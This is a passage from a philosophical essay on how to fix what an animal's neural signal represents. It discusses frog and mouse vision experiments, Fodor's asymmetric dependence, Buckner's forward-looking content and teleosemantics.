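They found four main types of fibre. The ones they thought most remarkable, which they called net convexity detectors, respond to small dark objects with curved or pointed edges. One of these fibres might cover a region of the visual field 7 degrees across. A dark square 8 degrees wide produced a good response when it entered this region corner first, but none when it entered straight edge first. Dimming the light by a factor of about 300 had little effect on the fibres' responses.

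One demonstration is close to the four-cell design. The experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, it did not respond. The object moved in both of the last two cases, but the fibre responded only when the object moved relative to the background.

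A magnet with a black dot on it gives the frog the cue without a fly. A motionless fly doesn't give the cue, and the frog's behaviour suggests that it would go uneaten, since Lettvin and colleagues note that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. Both cases indicate that the frog responds to small moving objects rather than to flies as such. Lettvin and colleagues nevertheless said they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. This concerns what the fibres are good for, and philosophers have since argued at length about whether that settles what they represent.

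Other scientists disliked the names. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper on the rabbit's retina in which Horace Barlow and his colleagues largely agreed with Lettvin's group, but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units". The names are also inconsistent with one another. The frog's optic nerve also contains fibres that respond when light dims over an area about 15 degrees wide, and more strongly when the moving object is larger and darker. These fibres are the frog's closest equivalent to the grazing animal's signal. Lettvin and colleagues named them net dimming detectors, after the cue, although they also wrote that a frog escapes its enemies mainly by seeing them.

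In experiments he began in the 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert moved a thin dark strip around a hungry toad. When the strip moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toad turned towards it and snapped. When it moved crosswise, the toad mostly ignored it. The strip's size, shape and darkness stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference. The cue is therefore much more specific than "small moving object". But no worm was present in either case, so we can't tell from this whether the toad's signal means "worm" or "thin thing moving lengthwise".

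In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen used a similar trick with young birds. They passed a cardboard silhouette over them that had wings in the middle, a short projection at one end and a long one at the other. It looked like a hawk, with a short neck and a long tail, when the short end was in front, and like a goose when the long end was. They reported that the hawk alarmed some birds more than the goose did. One possible explanation was that the birds had an inborn signal for hawks.

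Wolfgang Schleidt's experiments with turkeys, published in 1961, suggested another explanation. Turkeys that had seen few things fly overhead were alarmed by silhouettes of various shapes, and they stopped reacting to whichever shape they saw often, which is called habituation. Wild geese pass over far more often than hawks do, so a bird may have habituated to the goose. The original experimenters had kept the cardboard the same but not controlled what the birds had seen before. If Schleidt is right, "unfamiliar thing overhead" describes what alarmed the birds better than "hawk" does.

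### Mice under a dark disc

A modern experiment comes even closer to the shadow example. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner. After ten minutes under a plain grey screen, a black disc appeared above the mouse. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the visual field in a quarter of a second, as an approaching object would, stayed for another quarter of a second and disappeared. This happened 15 times, with half-second pauses. Most of the ten mice in the first group ran for the shelter, and the rest froze. Three of those that ran started within a quarter of a second, before the disc had reached its full size.

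Another ten mice saw four different displays, so that the experimenters could find out which features of the disc mattered.

| Display above the mouse | What it shares with the growing black disc | Mice that fled within a second |
|---|---|---|
| Growing black disc | everything | many |
| Growing white disc | growth | none |
| Shrinking white disc | moving dark edges, though they move inwards | none |
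| Disc of constant size that darkens | the overall loss of light | none |

Fewer mice ran to the shelter in the ten seconds after the other displays, and those that did ran much later. The black disc always came last, so any habituation to the displays would have weakened the response to it and not to the others. When the black disc appeared below the floor instead of above the mouse, no mice fled.

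A third group of ten mice saw black discs that grew at different speeds. The mice fled within a second only when the disc grew at 35 degrees per second. When it grew ten times faster, they sometimes fled but took longer to start. Growth ten times slower had no effect. In the last group, a moving pattern behind the disc made quick escapes much rarer.

These results count against "large shadow" as well as "hawk". A large shadow that only darkens the area above the mouse does not make it run within a second. The cue has to be dark, overhead and growing at about the right speed. Further displays could make this description more exact, but every display was a pattern on a screen, so the experiment compared cues with one another and never with a hawk. Yilmaz and Meister say the response is presumably a way of avoiding birds of prey, because that would explain why mice have it, but the screen displays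 provide no evidence for this explanation.

Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study, and the mice at the two sites behaved differently. The Harvard mice always ran from the black disc and never froze, and they reacted even less to the other displays. The experimenters suspected that the animals' living conditions were responsible, and reported only the Caltech results. As with the habituated birds, what triggers a signal can depend on facts about the animal as well as on the display.

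*Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a cell in the mouse's retina, the VG3 amacrine cell, that responds strongly to looming (the growth of an approaching shape) but not to related kinds of motion. It passes this activity on to two kinds of cell that carry signals from the eye to the brain. If an experimenter held the activity of such cells fixed, the disc might lose some or all of its effect, just as the shadow did under the goggles.

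### Criteria from neuroscience

Neuroscientists need a standard for claims that a brain area represents faces or places. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) propose four things to look for. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about it. It is specific to the feature if most variations in the response occur only when the feature changes. It is invariant to other features if they make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed. It is functional if the brain uses it, for instance to produce behaviour.

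They measure the first two with mutual information (I), expressed as a reduction in uncertainty, and entropy (H), the average uncertainty about a variable's value. For a feature s and a response r,

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

and specificity = I(s; r) / H(r).

Both range from 0 to 1. The table gives their values for the invented record. The last column shows the sensitivity that remains when we hold the next link in the chain fixed.

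| Feature (invented numbers) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity with the next link fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0, with the shadow fixed |
| Large shadow | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0, with the patch fixed |
| Dark patch on the eye | 1 | 1 | depends on what we know about the eye |

The signal removes only 18% of the uncertainty about whether a lion is near. When the shadow is held fixed, the signal is the same whether or not a lion is present, but it still changes with the shadow when the lion is held fixed. If the lion and the shadow were the only two candidates for what the signal represents, every figure would be evidence for the shadow.

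Pohl and colleagues stress that such results depend on which features the researcher includes. For example, if all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour may seem to represent ripeness. A researcher who includes ripe green apples will discover the mistake. Similarly, "large shadow" fits the results very well only if the experiment leaves out the patch.

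Functionality depends less on which features the researcher includes, because it concerns what happens after the signal. A group of cells may respond to shadows only because activity spills over from their neighbours, and contribute nothing to the animal's escape. The group would then be sensitive to shadows but not functional. To test whether the cells are functional, an experimenter has to change the signal itself, not just what triggers it.

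*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a strong response misleads about what a brain region represents. Its system, BrainTRACE, looks for parts of the human brain that represent things such as hands, food or traffic signs. An image generator first makes pictures that contain, say, a human face. An editing program then removes the face or replaces it with an animal's, changing as little else as possible. The system also makes pictures of related things, which for hands might include legs or robot hands. A region counts as specific to faces only if it responds more strongly to the original pictures than to the related and edited ones, including those that activate it most.

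Over 70% of the regions that researchers would have picked for 260 concepts based on strong responses failed this test. However, a computer model predicted the responses to the edited pictures from recordings of people looking at other photographs, and nobody viewed the edited pictures in a brain scanner. Golbari and colleagues checked their findings against real recordings when these included enough suitable pictures, and they suggest new scans for the other cases. The 70% figure is therefore partly a claim about their model of the brain.

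Editing pictures is a good way to separate a face from its background, since a face can occur against many backgrounds, but it's much less useful for separating a face from the look of a face. Removing the face from a picture also removes the eyes, the mouth and the oval outline, and a picture of a face contains no actual face. Like the experiment with the screen above the mice, this method compares one visible pattern with another.

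### When several cues trigger one signal

The best argument for "lion" concerns an animal that can detect lions in more than one way. Suppose the signal also occurs when the animal hears a roar or smells a lion. Bringing in a lion then makes the signal more frequent even if the experimenter keeps the shadow away, because the lion can still affect the animal through its roar and scent. A dark patch on the eye, a vibration of the eardrum and a chemical in the nose have little in common except that a lion can produce all of them, so it seems natural to say that the signal represents the lion.

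Dretske made an argument of this kind in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*. It is attractive because it picks out a distant cause without relying on anybody's intentions. It also allows for error, since a cloud or a recorded roar can trigger the signal when there is no lion. And it fits the way we think about ourselves, since we can recognise a friend by face, voice or handwriting without concluding that we are thinking about faces, voices or handwriting.

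As with the patterns on the frog's retina, one can reply that the signal might represent a list, here "lion-like shadow, or roar, or scent". This list fits every trial at least as well as "lion" does. If the experimenter holds all three cues fixed, the lion again makes no difference to the signal, and if the experimenter produces a cue without a lion, the signal still occurs. Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* makes the same point about people and cows. If we detect cows only by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure, then our concept of a cow correlates more reliably with those cues than with cows. We would mistake a horse for a cow if it wore a good cow costume and had a hidden loudspeaker and some manure with it.

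Dretske's answer was that an animal can learn new cues. Suppose the grazing animal starts to react to the cry of a bird that often calls when lions are about. If the signal's content were a list of cues, it would have to change each time the animal learned a new one, whereas the content "lion" could stay the same. An experimenter can test part of this by pairing a new sound with lions and seeing whether it comes to trigger the signal. If it does, that would favour "lion" over any fixed list.

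The argument wouldn't rule out that the signal represents a growing list of cues. A critic can say that the signal means more after the animal has learned the bird's cry, or that it always means "something that has gone with the earlier cues". If the new sound goes with predators of all kinds, learning it also doesn't favour "lion" over "predator" or "danger". The argument does show that the critic has to accept some rather odd contents, which is a reason to prefer "lion", though not a proof. It doesn't help with the original animal, whose signal has only one cue.

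The argument also requires that the different cues trigger the same signal, which is an empirical question. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that laboratory mice seem to freeze more under a looming shape overhead than when they smell a predator. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* tested two visual cues, with 30 trials of each, and found that a looming stimulus mainly made mice flee and a sweeping one mainly made them freeze. These cues may all feed into one danger signal, with other parts of the brain then choosing the response. Or the mouse may have separate signals, each with its own cue and response, in which case nothing unites the cues except our description of them. We can't tell which is true from behaviour alone. We would have to record from the cells and look for one that responds to several cues.

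### Do apes understand seeing?

Researchers who study whether animals know what others can see have the same problem. Experiments have convinced many of them that chimpanzees, scrub jays, macaques and ravens know this. In one such experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one and has to work out which pieces the dominant will take. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli reply that the subordinate may only track line of gaze, meaning whether an unobstructed straight line runs from the dominant's eyes to the food. Here seeing corresponds to the lion and line of gaze to the shadow.

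The philosopher Robert Lurz turned this reply into a method. We take any explanation in which an animal thinks that another sees something, find the observable facts that would lead it to think so, and replace the thought about seeing with a thought about those facts. If the new explanation makes the same predictions and is at least as plausible, the experiment has not shown that the animal understands seeing. Lurz argued that the experiments his fellow sceptics had suggested also fail this test, and he proposed one that he thought would pass.

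In Lurz's experiment, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee first compete for real yellow bananas and fake orange ones. The subordinate learns that the dominant takes the yellow bananas it can see and reach, but leaves the orange ones. Then the subordinate, alone, looks at toys and other objects through transparent barriers, and learns that a red barrier makes yellow things look orange while a clear barrier doesn't change their color. In the test, a yellow banana lies behind a red barrier and an orange one behind a clear barrier, and the subordinate gets a small head start. If it goes for the yellow banana, Lurz would conclude that it expects the dominant to see that banana as orange. An animal that tracked only the dominant's line of gaze would expect the dominant to take the yellow banana, since the red barrier is transparent.

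Buckner replies that Lurz has not applied his own method thoroughly enough. The subordinate's evidence about how things look to the dominant includes the colour of the barrier as well as the line of gaze. It could have learned to treat a yellow object behind a red barrier like an orange object in plain view. Since it also knows that the dominant leaves orange bananas alone, it would then go for the yellow banana behind the red barrier without any idea of what the dominant sees.

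Buckner illustrates this kind of learning with a Japanese colleague who was taking driving lessons in Germany. In Japan, a flashing red light at night means a driver must stop, and a flashing yellow light means the driver has right of way. When the colleague saw a German driver slow down at a flashing yellow light, he realised that the light worked like a flashing red one in Japan, and could then predict how traffic on the other road would behave. A chimpanzee might likewise learn that two situations that look different lead to the same behaviour.

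A cleverer experiment could rule out this explanation, but sceptics could then use the same recipe to produce a longer list of cues. Buckner objects that the recipe applies equally to how people represent cows. Unless the sceptics are willing to say that people represent only cowish looks, moos and smells, they need to explain why the chimpanzee's case is different. He concludes that the two sides will not settle their dispute by experiment until they agree on when one animal's state counts as representing another's, or stop talking about representation altogether. He suggests developing Dretske's 1986 approach, which he thinks offers a charitable reading of what believers in animal mind-reading claim and a direction for new research.

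## Using counterfactuals to pick out the content

An experimenter can find out what triggers a signal without learning which triggers are mistakes. Some philosophers use counterfactuals to identify the mistakes. Jerry Fodor asked which triggers would still work if others stopped working. Cameron Buckner asks how an animal would change its signal if the signal led it to expect something that did not happen.

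### Fodor's conditions

Fodor proposed his answer, asymmetric dependence, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). He wanted to explain robustness, his term for the way a mental symbol can mean "cow" even though other things sometimes cause it (*Fodor*, Lancaster University course notes). On his account, the wrong causes set off a signal only because the right cause does, and not the reverse.

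Suppose someone sees a cow in a dark field and takes it for a horse. The cow has triggered a brain signal that horses usually trigger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the signal means "horse" if it meets three conditions.

- It is a law that horses trigger the signal.
- Anything else that actually triggers the signal can do so only because horses can, whereas horses could still trigger it if the other thing could not.
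- This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the person acquired the signal.

The horse signal seems to meet all three. Horses regularly trigger it in daylight. If the person stopped responding to the look of a horse, neither horses nor the cow would trigger the signal, because the cow triggered it only by looking like a horse in the dark. But if the person bought a torch and could recognise cows at night, horses would still trigger the signal. The cow's link to the signal therefore depends on the horse's link, but not the other way round, so the signal means "horse" and the cow has caused an error.

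The theory excludes "horse or cow" for the same reason, since horses would still trigger the signal even if cows did not. It also deals with the question about Fido, since Fido makes people think of dogs only because dogs themselves can.

The third condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs. Food made them salivate, and later a bell did too, because it had been paired with food. The bell's effect depended on food's past effect, but nobody thinks that salivating is a thought about food. Once a dog has learned this response, the bell could keep making it salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

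### Two places to break a link

The result for the horse depends on how we imagine each link breaking. Robert Cummins shows this in *Covariance II* with a shrew that triggers someone's mouse symbol by looking like a mouse. If we stopped mice from triggering the symbol by changing mice, for example with a disfiguring disease, shrews would still trigger it. If we instead stopped the look of a mouse from triggering the symbol, neither animal would trigger it, whichever one we had meant to exclude.

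Fodor gets the asymmetry he needs only by breaking the mouse's connection to the symbol between the look and the symbol, and the shrew's connection between the shrew and the look. Cummins admits he has no decisive objection to using different rules for the two cases, but he doubts that such a complicated condition could explain why the symbol means "mouse".

Another problem with this mixed rule is that we can apply it in reverse. If we break the shrew's link by cutting the connection between the look and the symbol, mice also stop triggering the symbol. If we break the mouse's link by changing how mice look, shrews still trigger it. The shrew now seems to be the basic cause. To prevent this, Fodor needs a reason to treat mice and shrews differently that doesn't appeal to what the symbol means.

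One might reply that we should consider the smallest change that would break each link. Learning to tell shrews from mice is a much smaller change than ceasing to respond to anything that looks like a mouse. Cummins answers that some people may never be able to tell the two apart, and that learning about shrews might only make them unsure about both.

Fodor could also deny that these imagined changes are decisive. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes Fodor's view that lawful relations among properties are more basic than counterfactual truths about individuals, and that we can know of such a relation without knowing which counterfactuals it makes true. The dependence might then be real even though our questions about disfigured mice have confusing answers. But then we need another way to find out which law depends on which, and it isn't clear what that would be for the grazing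 animal.

### Why the condition selects the patch

The table compares two rules for applying the second condition to the grazing animal. Under the uniform rule, we always break a link at the cause's end, so that lions stop casting shadows, or shadows stop darkening the eye. Under the mixed rule, we break the candidate's link at the signal and its rival's link at the rival's end.

| Candidate and rival | Passes under the uniform rule | Passes under the mixed rule |
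|---|---|---|
| Horse, against cow at night | no | yes |
| Lion, against cloud | no | yes |
| Cloud, against lion | no | yes |
| Lion, against large shadow | no | no |
| Large shadow, against lion | yes | yes |
| Large shadow, against dark patch | no | no |
| Dark patch, against large shadow | yes | yes |

Lions trigger the signal only through their shadows, so if shadows stopped triggering it, lions would too. If lions always approached from the side away from the sun, they would stop triggering the signal, but other large shadows would still trigger it. The lion's link to the signal therefore depends on the shadow's, but not the reverse. The shadow's link depends on the link between the dark patch and the signal, so the patch is the only candidate that passes every comparison under either rule. The direct effects disappeared in the same order when the experimenter held successive links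 fixed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same problem for a dog that someone recognises by a single pattern on the eye. We can restate the argument entirely in terms of laws, since a defender might object that Fodor's condition concerns laws and that a shadow's position in a causal chain doesn't make its law more basic. The law that lions trigger the signal holds because lions cast shadows and shadows trigger the signal. If either of those laws failed, the lion law would fail too, but the law that shadows trigger the signal doesn't depend on lions casting shadows.

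Choosing the patch as the content also removes all the errors from the invented record, because the signal occurs exactly when there is a patch. A cloud triggers the escape signal only by producing a patch, whereas a cow can trigger the horse signal when no horse is there.

*Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* argues that a dependence of this kind need not involve meaning. Scurvy seems to be an example. Long sea voyages once caused scurvy only because a lack of vitamin C causes it, and a lack of vitamin C would still cause it if every ship carried fruit. Scurvy therefore seems to meet the conditions for meaning "lack of vitamin C", but a disease can't be false.

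Suppose the animal can also detect lions by their roar and scent. Lions would then still trigger the signal if their shadows did not, so the link between lions and the signal no longer depends on any single cue. However, each cue would also still trigger the signal if lions stopped producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that there may then be no basic law on which all the others depend, and so no content under Fodor's theory. On the mixed rule, "lion" would be a better candidate than any single cue, but a worse one than the complete list of cues. A defender could answer that an open-ended list of sights, sounds and smells is too disorderly to appear in a law.

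Fodor argued that his theory doesn't select nearby causes as the content. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute his reasons. Even if his argument works for humans, an animal with only one cue offers little support for it.

Fodor was willing to accept that a frog's signal means something less specific than "fly". Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, quotes his remark that frogs "are prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever". Bee-bees are small metal pellets, which frogs cannot tell from flies. A person may also swat at something that only looks like a fly, but can discover the mistake. If the frog's signal doesn't mean "fly" because the frog can't discover its mistake, it is hard to see why the signal of an animal that runs from every cloud should mean "lion".

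Even the patch may fail the second condition, because an electrode or a drug could trigger the signal without depending on the link between the patch and the signal. Fodor might reply that his condition covers only actual causes, and that nobody has put an electrode in this animal. But if a stray nerve discharge triggered the signal even once, it would be an actual cause and would raise the same problem.

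Robert Rupert's best-test theory (1999) avoids this difficulty by counting actual encounters. It is the best-trigger rule restricted to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one kind triggers a signal in four of six encounters, a second in all three of its encounters and a third in one of four, so the signal means the second kind. Shadows and patches probably aren't natural kinds, which would exclude them. But if elephants cast a large shadow on the animal more reliably than lions do, the theory implies that the signal means "elephant" rather than "lion".

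### Does the dependence presuppose the content?

Several critics object that Fodor's dependence holds only because the signal already has its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the objection with a person who takes a fox for a dog. The signal is a chemical event in the brain, and it is puzzling that foxes can cause it only because dogs can. If we explain this by saying that the person associates the signal with dogs and mistakes the fox for one, we assume the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

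The objection seems right for the grazing animal. We can describe everything a cloud does to the animal without mentioning lions. The cloud blocks the light, a dark patch spreads across the eye and the signal follows. Nothing in this process makes the cloud's effect depend on the lion's. Someone who insists that clouds trigger the signal only because lions do is probably assuming that the animal mistakes clouds for lions.

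Cummins argues that a signal can also have a definite meaning without the asymmetry. He imagines a tribe that needs mice, which are so rare that a girl called Broomhilda learns to catch them by practising on shrews and has never seen a mouse. Shrews trigger her symbol only because the tribe wants mice, and mice would trigger it only because she practised on shrews. Each link depends on the other, yet Cummins thinks the symbol means "mouse". Fodor answered that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins calls this rather ad hoc.

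*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we must ask whether the laws governing actual thinkers have the relations Fodor's theory requires. It rejects the defence that, since Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for meaning, it is enough to describe a possible creature that satisfies them. Even if a theory gives the right answer for an imaginary animal, we learn little from it about a real one whose signal doesn't satisfy its conditions.

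Learning could produce a suitable dependence without presupposing any meaning. Suppose an animal keeps running from shadows only as long as lions sometimes follow them. If lions stopped casting shadows, it would eventually stop running from clouds too. Clouds would therefore trigger the signal only because lions do, and a purely physical account of learning could explain why. But because unlearning takes time, the first cloud after lions stopped casting shadows would still make the animal run, so the dependence would fail Fodor's third condition.

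### What would correct the signal

Buckner's theory relies on this kind of change over time. Suppose a signal now responds to a set of features F in an environment E. When the animal's expectations fail, it can revise the signal through error-correction learning. On Buckner's account, the signal's content is the property F+ that this learning, when it functions properly, makes the signal systematically likely to indicate better in E, if it revises the signal at all. He calls this content forward-looking because it depends on what the signal would come to indicate through learning, not on what it has indicated so far.

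He illustrates the process with a plastic duck. An animal sees the decoy, its duck signal occurs, and it expects feathers and quacking because these have come with ducks before. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal adjusts the signal, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking and less to shape. If the change leads to fewer failed expectations, it tends to last. Otherwise, further errors lead to further changes.

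Buckner bases the details on Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is an artificial neural network that predicts its next input from its present one and uses the prediction error to adjust its connections. The network has to separate situations that lead to different outcomes, but it has too few internal units to memorise everything, so it also has to merge situations that lead to the same outcome. Buckner finds the pressure to separate situations in William James's description of learning to tell claret from Burgundy. The wines tasted almost identical to James at first, but with practice he came to notice the slight differences that predicted the label.

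Such learning tends to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together. A signal can have its content before it reaches a stable group, as long as it is close enough that further learning would very probably take it there.

Buckner argues that to detect a mistake, the animal only has to compare what it expects now with what it senses now. It needs no information about ducks as such, or about where its learning will end. Not every revision counts as correct. An animal might respond to the decoy by ignoring anything with feathers, but this would produce more errors, and later learning would tend to undo it.

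### Two animals under the same clouds

Two hypothetical grazing animals live through the invented record. Both begin by running from every large shadow, though four shadows in five come without a lion. The first never changes, however many clouds pass over it. The second expects a growl, a lion's scent or a chase after the signal, and none of these follows a cloud. So it gradually gives more weight to cues that distinguish a lion's shadow from a cloud's, such as how fast the edge moves or whether the grass rustles, until clouds no longer trigger the signal. If it learned to ignore every shadow that no lion casts, about three-quarters of its signals would come with a lion.

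On Buckner's theory, the second animal's signal means "lion" because it is coming to indicate lions. It already meant "lion" when the first cloud triggered it, so it was false then. The first animal's signal has no forward-looking content. Buckner says the same of the frog's signal, because the frog never stops snapping at pellets.

The theory distinguishes the two animals even though they run from the first cloud in exactly the same way. Neither the record of their early behaviour nor Fodor's conditions could show this difference. An experimenter can apply the theory by letting the animal discover its mistakes and seeing what it learns.

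Watching whether the animal runs would not be enough to show whether it has learned to tell lions from shadows. An animal that stops running from all shadows, including those of lions, has only habituated. One that keeps running may have learned the difference but still prefer to be safe, since an unnecessary run does much less harm than staying near a lion. And an animal that runs at once may never find out whether a lion was there. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the signal itself has changed.

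Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tried something similar with ravens, which hide food and behave differently when another raven is watching. They first trained the birds to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. Each bird then hid its own food next to a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. No other bird was present, so there was no line of gaze to follow. The ravens hid their food as they did when another bird could see them through the open window, and not as they did when the window and peepholes were closed.

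Buckner concludes that the ravens represented seeing all along and used the peephole as a new cue for it. The peephole test is better evidence than another test with a visible competitor, because a raven that tracked only lines of gaze would have had nothing to track. But sceptics such as Lurz and Povinelli remained unconvinced. They could say that the birds had learned to treat an open peephole like an open window. Buckner once said the same kind of thing about Lurz's chimpanzees and coloured barriers, but he now counts such flexible learning as evidence that an animal represents seeing. The experiment supports his conclusion only if we accept his theory of what learning shows about content.

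The theory also doesn't guarantee that the signal represents "lion" rather than "predator" or "danger". If lions and leopards chase the second animal in the same way, it has no reason to distinguish them, and its signal may come to represent predators in general. If the animal learns only from being attacked, the signal might come to exclude lions that have just eaten. James suggested that we would hardly distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Likewise, where lions are the only predators, nothing would lead the animal to distinguish "lion" from "predator".

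### Noticing a mistake without learning from it

In *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), Krystyna Bielecka also thinks that an account of error should explain how a system can detect its own errors, and complains that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan allow for error without explaining this. She proposes that a system does so by detecting an incoherence, for instance between a signal that means "lion" and a sense of smell that detects no lion. Coherence can mislead, since an animal could make its states agree by ignoring its sense of smell. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on her book, argues that apparent counterexamples do not defeat the idea that coherence is a guide to truth.

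Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that learning from mistakes requires at least a simple form of representation, and that an ability to detect errors is evidence about what a system represents. Mark Bickhard goes further and requires any naturalistic theory of representation to account for error detection. But self-correction is not always evidence of content. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that a system can adjust itself by simple negative feedback, as a thermostat does, without being sensitive to what its model represents. Checking several sources of feedback against one another is better evidence of that sensitivity.

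They support their view with an argument about rational action. Alice, a student, waits for a bus to the university, unaware that the company has cancelled the service. Waiting won't get her there, so if she is rational, she must be misrepresenting her situation. The argument works well for Alice but not for the grazing animal, because running from every large shadow is a sensible policy when nearly one signal in five comes with a lion. The animal could therefore run from a cloud without being irrational or misrepresenting anything.

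An animal can also detect an error without learning from it. Imagine a third grazing animal that runs from a cloud, smells no lion and quickly calms down, but does the same under every later cloud. According to Buckner, Bielecka and Miłkowski require only that a system can detect its error, whereas he also requires a disposition to make the error less likely in future. The third animal meets their requirement but not his. Its calming down suggests that something it expected didn't happen, which is some evidence that the signal represents "lion", or at least more than "large shadow". Buckner's theory has to exclude this evidence.

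### Which future counts

An animal can have more than one possible future. If it stays among lions, its signal may come to indicate lions better. If it moves to an island where only falling rocks are dangerous, the signal may come to indicate rocks. Buckner's definition deals with this by specifying an environment and choosing the most probable course of learning in it. But we still have to decide how large the environment is and how long the animal will stay there. If hunters are about to kill the last lion in the area, it is unclear whether today's signal still means "lion", even though nothing in the animal or its past has changed. Artiga and Sebastián's objection that killing some bees should not change what an animal represents seems to apply here too.

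Buckner discusses a milder version of this problem. His three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. He thinks her concept already meant "cat", because she had learned about fur, whiskers and tails from cats and would very probably learn to exclude tigers. A reviewer asked why the concept might not come to mean "tiger" instead. Buckner replied that the relevant revision is the one that is overwhelmingly more likely. He allows that a concept midway between the two might split, and that a series of improbable revisions could change a concept's content. He sees these as questions for further research, not objections.

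But if content can change, learning may have changed what the second animal's signal meant, not revealed what it had meant all along. Perhaps the signal meant "large shadow" at first and was almost never wrong, and came to mean "lion" only after the animal had learned to ignore clouds. Buckner could reply that something must have been wrong at the start, or there would have been nothing to correct. But the error could lie in a separate expectation that a lion follows every large shadow. An animal with that false expectation would have the same disappointment even if its signal for shadows were correct.

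Recording the signal after the animal has stopped running from clouds could provide some evidence. If clouds still trigger the signal, the animal has changed what it expects or does after the signal, which may have meant "large shadow" throughout. If clouds no longer trigger it, learning has changed the signal itself, as Buckner's theory predicts, though someone could still argue that the signal acquired a new content in the process. Buckner also argues that we can't explain his daughter's mistake naturally unless she already had a concept of cats. This argument is less persuasive for an animal whose only cue is a shadow, because "large shadow" already explains why it runs.

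Animals that cannot learn from their mistakes raise a different problem. An animal that could have learned but dies too soon is not a problem, since the definition depends only on what would happen if learning revised its signal. But the original grazing animal may be unable to revise its signal at all. A reviewer suggested to Buckner that theories based on how a signal came to be stable might do better with the makeshift mechanisms of real brains. Buckner disagreed, arguing that if an animal cannot improve even when it has good evidence of its mistakes, we should not give its signal a content that goes beyond the best discrimination it can make.

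Such an animal still has content of some kind. Buckner thinks there may be several kinds, including a basic kind that comes from natural selection and another that comes from simple associative learning. His forward-looking kind builds on these, since the animal needs simpler signals for scents and sounds before it can notice that something it expected is missing. The theory therefore needs an account of what those simpler signals represent, and the learning process it describes cannot provide one.

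## Asking what the signal is for

Buckner's theory gives no forward-looking content to the signal of an animal that runs from every cloud and never learns better. But natural selection may have kept that signal because of something it did for the animal's ancestors. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that derive a signal's content from this kind of function, or what the signal is for, rather than from what triggers it or would trigger it in other circumstances.

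### Pumping and thumping

A heart makes a thumping noise whenever it pumps blood, but the heart is only for pumping. Most teleosemanticists explain this difference by history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and breed, while the noise didn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for the part. This is called a selected function.

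A heart has a selected function without anyone intending it, so the notion is compatible with Fodor's ban on explaining content by intentions. A part also keeps its function when it malfunctions. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even if it can no longer do so. A part can even have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function.

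We have to decide which ancestors count. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Some theorists therefore count only recent selection. On this view, if lions ate the grazing animal's distant ancestors but only leopards have hunted it since, its signal's function would now concern leopards.

Suppose the signal's function is to make the animal run when a lion is close. When a cloud triggers the signal, the animal runs needlessly, and the signal fails to perform its function. Teleosemantics counts this failure as a misrepresentation. The animal doesn't have to be defective for this to happen, just as a sperm can fail to reach an egg without being defective.

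This approach also gives a simple answer to the disjunction problem. Running from clouds never helped any ancestor, so clouds don't help explain why the signal exists, and the signal's history gives no reason to think it represents "lion or cloud". The harder question is whether that history supports "lion" over "lion's shadow".

### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Dretske raised this question in 1986 with the example of ocean bacteria that live only where there is very little oxygen. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down to the sediment on the ocean floor. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die.

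Dretske was looking for a case of natural misrepresentation that doesn't depend on human purposes, and this looks like one. He suggested that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate sediment with little oxygen, they misrepresent where it is when the bar magnet turns them the wrong way. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They do that correctly even next to the bar magnet, and the bacteria die because of oxygen, which the magnetosomes don't represent.

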